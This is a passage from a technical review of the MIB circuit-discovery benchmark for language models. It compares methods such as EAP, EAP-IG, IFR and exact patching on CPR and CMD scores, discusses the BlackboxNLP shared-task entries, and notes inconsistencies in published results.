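Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG-inputs as the best circuit-discovery method on average, by both CPR and CMD, in the final version of their paper, published in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its lead is large on CPR but so small on CMD that leaving out one combination of model and task would reverse it.

### Tasks, models and test sets

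Interpretability researchers had already studied two of MIB's four tasks heavily, IOI and arithmetic, but had done little work on the other two. One of those, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), consists of school science questions split into easy and hard subsets, which MIB scores separately.

| Task | Example | Training prompts | Prompts per test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 10,000 | 1,000 |
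| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | 34,400 additions, 17,400 subtractions | 1,000 for each operation |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered answers | 110 | 50 |
| ARC Easy / Challenge | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four lettered answers | 2,251 / 1,119 | 1,188 / 586 |

Each task has a public test set for trying out methods and a private test set of the same size that determines the leaderboard. The scores below are from the public sets unless stated otherwise.

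The four main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Counting ARC as two tasks, there are 20 combinations of model and task, but the results cover only 11. Qwen and Gemma have no arithmetic scores because they split numbers into digits, so many answers take more than one token. In the other seven missing combinations, the model's accuracy is below 75%. GPT-2 small, for example, picks the right letter on 30% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing. As a result, four of the 11 combinations use IOI and five use Llama.

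The counterfactual prompts use different numbers for arithmetic, and change the letters or the order of the answers for the two question tasks. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues swap the repeated name. In the counterfactual for the Mary-and-John prompt, Mary gives the apple, so the right answer becomes John. Their April 2025 preprint used the third-name prompt with Sally described in the first section, but the final version replaced it. After the swap, the empty circuit should favor John about as strongly as the full model favors Mary, so a circuit that favors neither name has an f of about 0.5.

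### Scores of the edge methods

Four edge methods that use a single pass or gradients ran on all 11 combinations. Each cell gives CMD (lower is better), then CPR (higher is better). EAP here uses counterfactual ablation, and the random scores are means over three seeds. The last row is a plain average of the published values.

| | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | IFR | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
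| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.72 / 0.28 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.06 / 1.29 | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.03 / 2.07 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.30 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 2.08 | 0.01 / 1.60 | 0.83 / 0.09 | 0.74 / 0.25 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
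| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.08 / 1.49 | 0.06 / 1.64 | 0.07 / 1.57 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.32 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.26 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 0.04 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 1.53 | 0.04 / 1.70 | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.68 / 0.32 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 1.04 | 0.30 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.74 / 0.26 |
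| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.74 / 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.075 / 0.93 | 0.068 / 1.56 | 0.095 / 1.30 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.27 |

On CPR, EAP-IG-inputs deserves its reputation. Among all the edge methods in the benchmark, including the ones too expensive to run everywhere, it has the highest CPR in seven combinations, ties for the highest in one and comes second in the other three. (On multiple choice in Gemma and Llama, neuron circuits from NAP-IG score higher still.)

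On CMD, EAP-IG-inputs leads alone in only one combination, multiple choice in Gemma, and shares the lead in four. EAP-IG-activations leads alone in three and EAP in two. EAP-IG-inputs has the best average because it never does very badly. The average for EAP-IG-activations is lowered by the two losses on the ARC questions in Llama mentioned earlier, which the paper does not explain.

EAP-IG-inputs has an average CMD 0.007 lower than plain EAP's, and all of that advantage comes from IOI in Qwen, where EAP has 0.15 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.02. Without that combination, EAP would have the better average, 0.068 against 0.073. EAP is also very slightly ahead (0.082 against 0.083) if each task gets equal weight, so that IOI no longer counts four times. These results give little reason to prefer either method for finding circuits that match the model, except that EAP needs less compute and EAP-IG-inputs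 had no failure like EAP's on IOI in Qwen.

CPR and CMD often rank methods differently on the same task and model. On the ARC Challenge questions, EAP-IG-inputs has the highest CPR of the edge methods, but its CMD is worse than EAP's. On multiple choice in Qwen, EAP-IG-activations has the best CMD of the three gradient methods and the worst CPR. The two scores use different circuits, so a method can rank components well for one score and badly for the other. The difference is extreme for EAP on IOI in Qwen, where the magnitude-selected circuits are fairly close to the full model, but the signed circuits have a CPR of 0.26, slightly below that of random circuits.

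The arithmetic row averages addition and subtraction, on which the two EAP-IG variants rank differently by small margins. EAP-IG-activations has the higher CPR on addition (0.98 against 0.96 for EAP-IG-inputs), and EAP-IG-inputs has the higher CPR on subtraction (1.03 against 0.99). Mueller and colleagues write that the CPR of EAP-IG-activations differs significantly between the operations, but their published values for it are 0.98 and 0.99, so the remark may be left over from earlier results. EAP's values differ far more, at 0.49 for addition and 0.61 for subtraction.

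### Exact patching and UGS

EActP and UGS ran on only three combinations, all in the two smallest models. The table repeats the gradient methods' scores on these three so the averages are comparable.

| | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EActP | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | 0.29 / 1.45 |
| UGS | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 | 0.09 / 1.04 |
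| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 0.77 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.04 / 1.55 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.03 / 1.41 |

EActP ranks first on both scores for IOI in GPT-2, but it does worse than EAP on IOI in Qwen, where its CMD is 0.49, more than three times EAP's. The Qwen result is surprising because EActP measures exactly what the attribution methods estimate.

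Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for this gap. They ran EActP on fewer examples because it is slow, and EActP scores each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Scoring edges alone cannot account for the gap, because EAP does the same, and less accurately. Mueller and colleagues add that UGS, which considers many edges at once, is not the top performer either.

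Using too few examples is a more plausible explanation, since a small sample could give many unimportant edges high scores. But noise should worsen both area scores, and on IOI in Qwen, EActP has a much higher CPR than EAP (1.21 against 0.26). The explanation is hard to check because the paper doesn't give the number of examples.

Whatever the cause, it affects more than the smallest circuits. By the same calculation as for NAP in the previous section, about 0.34 of EActP's CMD of 0.49 would have to come from the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges, where f would differ from 1 by 0.57 on average. So EActP's magnitude ranking seems to produce circuits that reproduce the model's behavior poorly, even with half the edges.

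On IOI in GPT-2, UGS ties with EAP-IG-inputs on CMD but has about half its CPR, which fits the earlier explanation that UGS is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. The IOI results in Qwen also fit this explanation, but the multiple-choice results don't. On multiple choice, UGS has the highest CPR of all edge methods, though only by 0.01, and its CMD of 0.20 is worse than that of all three gradient methods in the table. One possible reason is that the task has only 110 training prompts. UGS has to learn a separate value for every edge from them, so its mask may preserve the model's behaviour on those prompts but not on new ones.

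### IFR compared with random circuits

According to Mueller and colleagues, IFR does worse than the attribution methods but "still significantly better than random circuits". This is right on average for both scores, but in three of the 11 combinations IFR has a worse CMD and a lower CPR than random circuits. Its CMD is 0.75 against 0.69 for IOI in Gemma, 0.83 against 0.74 for IOI in Llama, and 0.76 against 0.74 for the ARC Challenge questions in Llama.

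IFR's average advantage over random circuits comes mostly from three other combinations. The differences in CMD add up to 1.29, of which arithmetic contributes 0.53, IOI in GPT-2 0.33 and multiple choice in Llama 0.26. In the remaining eight combinations, the advantage averages only about 0.02.

The word "significantly" does not refer to a reported statistical test. If IFR and random circuits were equally good and each combination were a coin toss, IFR would win at least eight of 11 about 11% of the time. This estimate is rough because the combinations share models and tasks, but it shows that the number of wins alone is not enough to establish that IFR is better than random. In the preprint, Mueller and colleagues said only that IFR was better than random "in most cases", which fits the final results better than the later wording.

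On IOI in Llama, IFR's f must be negative at some circuit sizes, meaning that some of its circuits favour the wrong name even more strongly than the empty circuit does. IFR uses no counterfactuals and its scores have no sign, so it can keep edges that carry no information about the answer or that favour the wrong one.

### The ablation used in discovery

MIB tests circuits with counterfactual ablation, but EAP can use other replacement values when it scores the edges. This changes its results a great deal:

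| Replacement in EAP's scores | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.29 |
| Optimal | 0.30 / 0.95 | 0.16 / 0.70 | 0.11 / 0.29 |

Mean ablation was also run on the other eight combinations. Counterfactual ablation has a better CMD than mean ablation in all 11 combinations and a better CPR in nine, with IOI in Qwen and Llama as the exceptions.

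Mueller and colleagues give two reasons for this. Counterfactual ablation resembles the test more closely, and it isolates what differs between the two prompts. EAP scores depend on the difference between an edge's original value and its replacement. An edge that carries only the fact that Mary and John are at the store has nearly the same value on both prompts, so its counterfactual score is close to 0. Leaving the edge out of the circuit has little effect on faithfulness, because the test fills in almost the same value from the counterfactual run.

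An average over thousands of prompts with other names does not contain Mary and John, so the same edge can have a large score when measured against it. The edge then takes up part of the budget without raising f. The same can happen with optimal ablation, which also uses one fixed value for all prompts. The optimal values in MIB also differ somewhat from those in the original method. Mueller and colleagues learned the values first and then used them in EAP, because learning them together with the mask would have taken too much compute.

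The advantage of counterfactual scores depends partly on the test. A test with mean ablation would penalize a circuit that lacks the edges carrying the two names. The results therefore show that counterfactual scores do well on counterfactual tests, but not that they find more of the mechanism. On the model with a known circuit, where the evaluation involves no ablation, EAP does slightly better with mean ablation than with counterfactual ablation (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.73).

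Mean and optimal ablation have about the same CMD on IOI, but optimal ablation has about half the CMD of mean ablation on multiple choice in Qwen and more than three times its CPR on IOI in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues also describe the two methods as scoring about the same, which fits the first result but not the other two.

### How stable the order is

The paper reports no error bars for any method. Even for the random circuits, it gives only the mean over three seeds. The private test sets partly substitute for error bars because they use the same scores on different prompts.

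On average, the private results agree with the public ones. EAP-IG-inputs is again first on both scores, with a CPR of 1.47 (1.23 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.89 for EAP) and a CMD of 0.068. Its CMD lead over EAP is 0.024, compared with 0.007 on the public sets, which is the best evidence that it is ahead on CMD at all. The lead is larger mainly because EAP does worse on the easier ARC questions in Llama.

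Individual combinations can change much more:

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| CMD, EAP, multiple choice in Qwen | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| CMD, EAP, ARC Easy in Llama | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| CMD, IFR, ARC Challenge in Llama | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| CPR, EAP, ARC Challenge in Llama | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| CPR, EAP-IG-inputs, ARC Challenge in Llama | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| CPR, EAP-IG-activations, ARC Easy in Llama | 0.71 | 0.27 |

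On the private Challenge questions, every gradient-based edge method has a CPR close to that of random circuits, and IFR, which ranked last on the public set, ranks first with 0.47. Yet the CMDs of the three main gradient methods change by at most 0.01 between the public and private sets. Both sets have 586 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall in CPR from 0.98 to 0.31. A difference in how the authors ran the two evaluations seems more likely, but they don't mention one.

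At least one apparent change between the public and private results may be a misprint. For EAP-IG-inputs on multiple choice, the public CPRs are 1.16 in Qwen, 1.64 in Gemma and 1.05 in Llama, and the private ones are 1.61, 1.05 and 0.95. The private values for Qwen and Gemma nearly match the public values for Gemma and Llama, as if someone had entered them one column too far left. The other gradient methods' scores hardly change on this task.

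A rerun reversed the order of two methods between the preprint and the final version. In the April 2025 preprint, Mueller and colleagues reported a CMD of 0.18 for EAP and 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs on multiple choice in Llama. In the final version, EAP-IG-inputs still has 0.14, but EAP has 0.09 and is now ahead. EAP also leads on the private set, but by less, with 0.12 against 0.14.

The final paper doesn't explain this change. It uses a different IOI counterfactual from the earlier version and smaller test sets for IOI and arithmetic, but neither affects multiple choice. Different training samples could be responsible, since Nikankin and colleagues found that resampling the data changes the sign of many edges' scores, and this task has few prompts to sample from.

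One rerun changed a score by 0.09, and so did switching between two test sets of 1,188 questions each. Both changes are larger than most of the CMD gaps between the three gradient methods, so a single combination is very weak evidence of how the leading methods rank. The gaps between these methods and IFR or random circuits are usually far too large for this noise to matter.

### Two averages on the leaderboard

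MIB's public leaderboard has separate tabs for CPR and CMD, and each row has two summary columns. "Average" is the plain mean of the method's scores. "Score" first puts each value through a sigmoid,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and then takes the mean. Mueller and colleagues added the sigmoid to keep combinations with a wide range of scores from dominating.

The curve is steepest at 0 and flattens as x grows, so the same improvement counts for less at a higher level. A rise in CPR from 0.25 to 0.99, roughly from a random circuit to the full model's level, adds 0.17 after the sigmoid. A rise from 2.08 to 3.20 is larger in plain CPR but adds only 0.07. Two invented methods with these scores show that the order can depend on the average:

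| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Plain mean | Mean of sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 3.20 | 0.25 | 1.725 | 0.762 |
| Method Y | 2.08 | 0.99 | 1.535 | 0.809 |

X has the higher plain mean because it far overshoots on one task, even though it fails on the other. Y works on both tasks and ranks higher after the sigmoid is applied. Most users would probably prefer Y, so the sigmoid helps in this case.

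The sigmoid makes little difference to the benchmark's own results. The CPR order over all 11 combinations stays the same, with 0.81 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.77 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.71 for EAP. On the three combinations that include EActP, it has a higher plain mean than EAP-IG-activations, 1.45 to 1.41. After the sigmoid, both average 0.793, because EActP's lead depended on its CPR of 2.30 on GPT-2.

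The sigmoid is a crude way to put tasks on one scale because it applies the same curve to every column, regardless of the range of scores possible on each task. If good and bad methods had CPRs of 3 and 2 on one task and 1 and 0 on another, the first task would count much less than the second.

For CMD, lower scores are better. CMD cannot be negative, so a perfect method scores 0.5, while random circuits score about 0.67. The three gradient methods all score near 0.52, within 0.01 of each other and in the same order as before.

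### Missing results

EActP, UGS and EAP with optimal ablation each have scores for three of the 11 combinations. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week to run. They call this limit arbitrary and do not apply it to leaderboard submissions. For the larger models, UGS needed more than 80 gigabytes of GPU memory even when it processed one prompt at a time.

EActP is difficult to use on Llama-3.1 8B because it needs a separate run for each edge. The model has about 1.59 million edges, 49 times as many as GPT-2 small when counted the same way. EAP-IG-activations takes five steps per layer, or only 160 steps in Llama, so it is slower than EAP-IG-inputs but still feasible.

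These gaps distort any average over the available scores. On the three combinations where UGS has scores, its mean CMD is 0.087, which is worse than the 0.030 of EAP-IG-activations. EAP-IG-activations has a worse overall average, 0.095 across all 11 combinations, only because it also ran on the ARC questions in Llama, where UGS has no scores.

The leaderboard lets users filter by model and task and recalculates both averages, so methods can be compared fairly, though on fewer model-task combinations. On the three combinations where every edge method ran, EAP-IG-activations has the best CMD, ahead of EAP-IG-inputs, so the headline result for CMD does not hold for them. All three use models with at most half a billion parameters, so they cannot show whether exact patching would succeed in a larger model, as it did in GPT-2, or fail, as it did in Qwen.

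## Methods built to raise CPR and CMD

The methods in the previous section mostly predate CPR and CMD. The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting neural language models ran a shared task in which teams competed on these two scores. Arad and colleagues received eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. The entry with the best CPR averaged 1.83 across three combinations of model and task, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs. Both scored 0.03 on CMD. The size of the CPR gain depends on which published baseline one uses.

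The three mandatory combinations of task and model were IOI in GPT-2 small, IOI in Qwen and multiple choice in Qwen. Only one team submitted results for any others.

### Averaging and refining scores

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods, hypothesising that each is biased towards different components. Their parallel ensemble gives every edge the average of its scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. The researchers assumed these scores were comparable because all three methods estimate the effect of exact patching. They also tried a weighted average, the maximum (which keeps an edge if any method scores it highly) and the minimum (which keeps an edge only if all three do), but the plain mean worked best.

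Their sequential ensemble uses the scores of a fast method as the starting point for a slower one:

1. Take the size of each edge's EAP-IG-inputs score, ignoring its sign, and rank the edges within each layer.
2. Convert the ranks into probabilities of keeping each edge, so that the mask starts out removing about 90% of the edges in GPT-2 or 95% in Qwen.
3. Train the mask for 1,000 steps by edge pruning.
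4. Restore the signs, which the mask lacks.

Ranking within layers gives the top edge of every layer the same starting probability, even in layers that contribute little to the task, so training must correct for this.

The hybrid ensemble averages the sequential ensemble's scores with those of the three EAP methods. Each cell below gives the CMD, then the CPR, that Mondorf and colleagues report on the private test sets.

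| | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 | 0.03 / 1.59 |
| Parallel | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 1.59 |
| Sequential | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 | 0.04 / 1.75 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 | 0.03 / 1.83 |

The parallel ensemble improves CPR on both IOI combinations but loses as much on multiple choice, where two of the three methods it combines are weak. The hybrid at least matches both other ensembles on CPR in every column, which is the best argument for combining them.

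About three quarters of the hybrid's gain in CPR comes from IOI in GPT-2. The baseline's CPR there was already 1.89, so the gain is probably mostly extra overshoot.

### Choosing edges differently

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they turn them into a circuit. They tested three techniques.

**Bootstrapping** aims to remove edges whose scores have an unreliable sign. It draws 10 new training sets from the original one, with replacement, and scores every edge on each. From the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of an edge's 10 scores, it computes the interval

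μ ± 1.96 · σ / √10

and keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a threshold on one side. The mean becomes the edge's new score.

This filter is more lenient than it looks because its interval divides σ by √10. Suppose an edge has μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.02 (invented figures) and the threshold is 0. About one resample in six would give the edge a negative score, but its interval runs from 0.008 to 0.032, so the edge stays. A standard bootstrap interval omits the division and would run from −0.019 to 0.059. Because the divisor grows with the number of resamples, drawing more of them also makes the filter more lenient, even though it adds no new information.

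**The positive-negative ratio** reserves part of the budget for helpful edges. With a budget of 1,000 edges and a ratio of 0.6, the method first takes the 600 edges with the highest scores, then takes 400 of the remaining edges by magnitude. This is meant to stop strong negative edges from taking up too much of a small circuit, a problem with magnitude selection described earlier.

**Integer linear programming** replaces greedy selection. A solver looks for the set of at most k edges with the highest total score, requiring every node in the circuit to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge (the input and output need only one of these).

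In the small network used earlier, greedy selection with a budget of two edges took the path through B, for a total score of 0.9 (0.4 + 0.5). With the same budget, integer programming takes the path through A, for a total of 1.0 (0.9 + 0.1). But A has only one input and one output, so accurate scores for its two edges would be equal. If the 0.1 is right and the 0.9 is an error, integer programming has chosen the worse circuit despite its higher total score.

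Something similar seems to happen in real models. Nikankin and colleagues found that integer programming reached much higher total scores than greedy selection without making circuits much more faithful. They concluded that the attribution scores are the weak point. They also note that the solver scales poorly, so their paper leaves out Llama.

For CMD, they chose integer programming with the positive-negative ratio, and for CPR, integer programming with bootstrapping. These are their results on the public test sets:

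| | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.037 | 0.037 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.066 | 0.076 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.185 | 0.182 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.088 | 0.091 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| Mean | 0.075 | 0.077 | 2.54 | 2.56 |

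The new methods win four of six task-model combinations on each score, though the CMD win on IOI in Qwen is too small to show after rounding. But their average CMD is slightly worse than with greedy selection, and the gain in CPR is sizeable only on IOI in Qwen.

The ratio added little in validation. In four of the six combinations, integer programming had exactly the same CMD with and without it. In the other two, both in Gemma, lower ratios improved CMD, but ratios of 0.6 and above gave the same CMD as no ratio. This is odd because a higher ratio is a stricter condition, and the paper does not explain it.

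With greedy selection, bootstrapping improved CPR in all six combinations but worsened CMD in four, including a rise from 0.03 to 0.28 on IOI in Qwen. This may be because the edges removed by the filter are missing from circuits of every size. Signed selection would add many of these edges late anyway, but a 50% circuit may need them to match the full model.

Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent components may make circuits behave more like the whole model. The validation results mostly suggest the opposite, and Nikankin and colleagues did not use bootstrapping in the method they chose for CMD.

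### A large loss on multiple choice in Llama

This team's shared-task results cover nine combinations, including three in Llama. On multiple choice in Llama, its entry has a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs, but a higher CPR (1.22 compared with 1.05). By the calculation used for NAP and exact patching, f would differ from 1 by about 0.5 on average at 20% and 50% of the edges.

The findings paper does not discuss this result. It labels the entry with all three techniques, so bootstrapping may be the cause, as it was for the high CMDs in Qwen. But if the team used its preferred combination for each score, the 0.45 and the 1.22 come from different techniques as well as different circuits, so a user who wanted one procedure for both purposes could not tell from them how well it would do.

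### Scoring whole paths

*IPE* ("isolating path effects"; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores complete paths from the input to the output. When exact patching replaces the value on an edge from u to v, the output of v changes and every later node that reads from v receives the change, so the edge's score includes the effects of many paths. IPE passes the change along a single path and leaves everything else unchanged.

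For a path a → b → c → output, the calculation starts with the change in a's output, Δa. To remove the path, Δa is minus a's output. To test it against a counterfactual, Δa is a's output on the counterfactual prompt minus its output on the original one. The change then passes through each node in turn:

Δb = b(x_b + Δa) − b(x_b)

Δc = c(x_c + Δb) − c(x_c)

Here x_b and x_c are the inputs of b and c in the undisturbed run. The path's effect is the change in the logits from adding Δc to the final residual stream.

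GPT-2 small has too many paths to test individually, so IPE searches backwards from the output. It scores each partial path and extends only those whose effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path never matters more than its final part. The assumption can fail when two paths with opposite effects share a final part, because the shared part then looks unimportant and the search drops both.

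MIB needs scores for edges, so Brunello and colleagues give each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths that contain it.

| | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPE, removal | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| IPE, counterfactual | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| Random | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |

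On GPT-2, counterfactual IPE nearly matches exact patching, the best baseline. In Qwen, its CPR on IOI is only slightly above that of random circuits. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges for a model with twice as many layers, because it keeps returning to the same edges on different paths. This is plausible, since edges that appear on no selected path all score 0, which makes their order in the larger circuits arbitrary. Lowering the threshold would test this explanation but require more compute.

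IPE's circuit for IOI in GPT-2 contains 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. These figures don't account for any extra nodes or edges that IPE included, so the full model would score 100% on both.

### Tuning to the score

Mondorf and colleagues chose the settings for edge pruning by searching for the lowest value of CMD − CPR on the validation set. If both scores came from the same curve, this would be a sensible target. With A for the overshoot and B for the shortfall, as before,

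CMD − CPR = (A + B) − (1 + A − B) = 2B − 1

MIB selects different circuits for CPR and CMD. Overshoot in the signed circuits raises CPR without adding to CMD, so the search can lower its target by producing more overshoot. If both scores used the same circuits, overshoot would cancel out and only a smaller shortfall would lower the target.

On IOI in GPT-2, CMD also has less room to improve than CPR. The baseline's CMD is 0.02 or 0.03, so a perfect CMD would lower the target, CMD − CPR, by at most 0.03, while the sequential ensemble's gain in CPR lowered it by 0.48. In practice, minimizing the target on this task means maximizing CPR. Consistent with this, the sequential ensemble has a higher mean CPR than the baseline but a slightly worse mean CMD.

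The search covered ten settings with two or three values each, for 17,496 possible combinations, and the team ran it separately for each model and task. The validation set for multiple choice has only 50 questions. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the positive-negative ratio separately for each model and task. Mueller and colleagues used five steps for EAP-IG-inputs throughout rather than tuning it to each task, so part of an entry's lead may reflect the extra tuning.

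Private test sets help detect overfitting to the validation prompts, because a setting that worked only on those prompts would score lower on new ones. The hybrid's CPR did not fall (for GPT-2 on IOI, it was 2.23 on the public set and 2.43 on the private one). A setting that exploits the score itself could still do well on the private sets, because they use the same score.

Better selection produces circuits that score higher. These gains are not evidence that a method measures edge importance more accurately, since a better selection rule could be added to any scoring method. The model with a known circuit would be a useful check, because its AUROC depends only on the edge scores, but none of the shared-task entries has a published result for this model.

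### Three versions of one baseline

The findings paper states that all its results come from the private test sets. That seems true of the entries, but the baseline rows match the public results in the benchmark paper. Mueller and colleagues also published results on the private test sets, and Mondorf and colleagues give a third set of figures. The rows below are all for EAP-IG-inputs, and the last column shows how much higher the hybrid's mean CPR of 1.83 is than each row's.

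| Source | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Mean CPR | Hybrid's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings paper | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 1.55 | 0.28 |
| Mueller and colleagues, private | 0.03 / 1.89 | 0.02 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 1.61 | 1.74 | 0.09 |
| Mondorf and colleagues, private | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.24 |

The two private rows agree on CPR for IOI but differ on multiple choice, where one has 1.61 and the other 1.15. The 1.61 may have been entered in the wrong column, as suggested in the previous section. The 1.15 supports this because it is close to the public result of 1.16. The hybrid's lead is therefore probably about 0.24.

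Mondorf and colleagues list the same CMD figures for EAP-IG-inputs that Mueller and colleagues list for EAP-IG-activations. If they copied the wrong row, the correct mean for EAP-IG-inputs is 0.04, and the hybrid is slightly ahead of it on CMD instead of tied. The hybrid would still be tied with EAP-IG-activations.

The choice of baseline also affects the edge-selection entry's results. Excluding multiple choice, where the private baseline is doubtful, the entry has a higher CPR than the public EAP-IG-inputs baseline in five of six combinations. Compared with the private baseline, its CPR is higher in three, tied in one and lower in two. On IOI, its CPRs in GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma are 1.89, 1.71 and 3.01, all within 0.02 of the private baseline. The clear gain on IOI is in Llama, where its CPR is 2.39 against the baseline's 2.04.

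Scores from the teams' own runs are even harder to compare with the published ones. Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the baselines on the public test sets and advise readers to treat their own scores on those sets with caution. Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 2.51 for their method on IOI in GPT-2, but the shared task lists 1.89. Their greedy baseline for multiple choice in Qwen has a CMD of 0.18, compared with 0.08 in the benchmark paper. These gaps are many times larger than most of the reported improvements, so only comparisons within the same set-up are informative.

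The findings paper also appears to misplace one of IPE's results. It lists a CMD of 0.54 under arithmetic in Llama, a combination that Brunello and colleagues did not test. In their paper, 0.54 is the CMD for multiple choice in Qwen.

### Methods from 2026

Arad and colleagues left the leaderboard open after the shared task, and several papers have since used CPR or CMD. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applied RelP to MIB's integrated-gradients baselines and reported CMD for all five Llama tasks. In February, Saurez and colleagues published the gradient-free method described earlier.

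*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026) instead uses the scores to test whether circuits explain a model's mistakes. It builds EAP-IG circuits with MIB's prompts and size budgets, and separates the prompts that the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. On the ARC Challenge test set, Llama answers 464 questions correctly and 122 incorrectly. MIB excludes Gemma and Qwen on this task, where their accuracies are only 60% and 54%, but the paper includes them because it studies incorrect answers.

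JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues published in October, does not train on faithfulness. It looks for groups of components whose removal damages the task most:

1. Give every component a trainable value and draw random groups, favouring components with high values.
2. Replace the outputs of a group with their counterfactual values, and hold some later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate.
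3. Measure how far the logit difference falls, and adjust the values to favour groups that cause larger falls.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller groups, then rank the components by the adjustments recorded during training.

Scoring components one at a time can understate a component's importance if later components compensate for its removal. Holding later components fixed addresses this. On IOI in GPT-2, removing the Name Mover Heads has an effect of 0.14, because backup heads take over, while removing the backups has an effect of 0.74, so the backups look more important than the heads they replace. When the calculation also averages over cases where some later components are held fixed, the effects are 1.16 for the Name Mover Heads and 0.60 for the backups.

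JuntaLearner averaged a CMD of about 0.24 on MIB's public test sets in a single run without tuning. This is better than the 0.32 of NAP-IG, MIB's stronger neuron method, but much worse than the 0.07 of EAP-IG-inputs. The comparison is approximate because JuntaLearner ranks whole components.

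## What the area leaves out, and other ways to compare methods

Two faithfulness curves can cross, so that one method is better for small circuits and the other for large ones. A single area does not show the crossing, because the difference between two CPRs is

CPR(A) − CPR(B) = ∫₀¹ (f_A(k) − f_B(k)) dk

and the sizes where A is higher offset the sizes where B is higher. This happens with the invented methods A and B from the section on weights. A is better at budgets from 0.2% to 5% and B at budgets from 10% to 50%, but their CPRs of 0.921 and 0.925 look like a tie.

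Curves also cross in practice, as do the two that Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare for subject-verb agreement. The early curve is higher for the smallest circuits, but the late curve overshoots at larger sizes and has the higher CPR.

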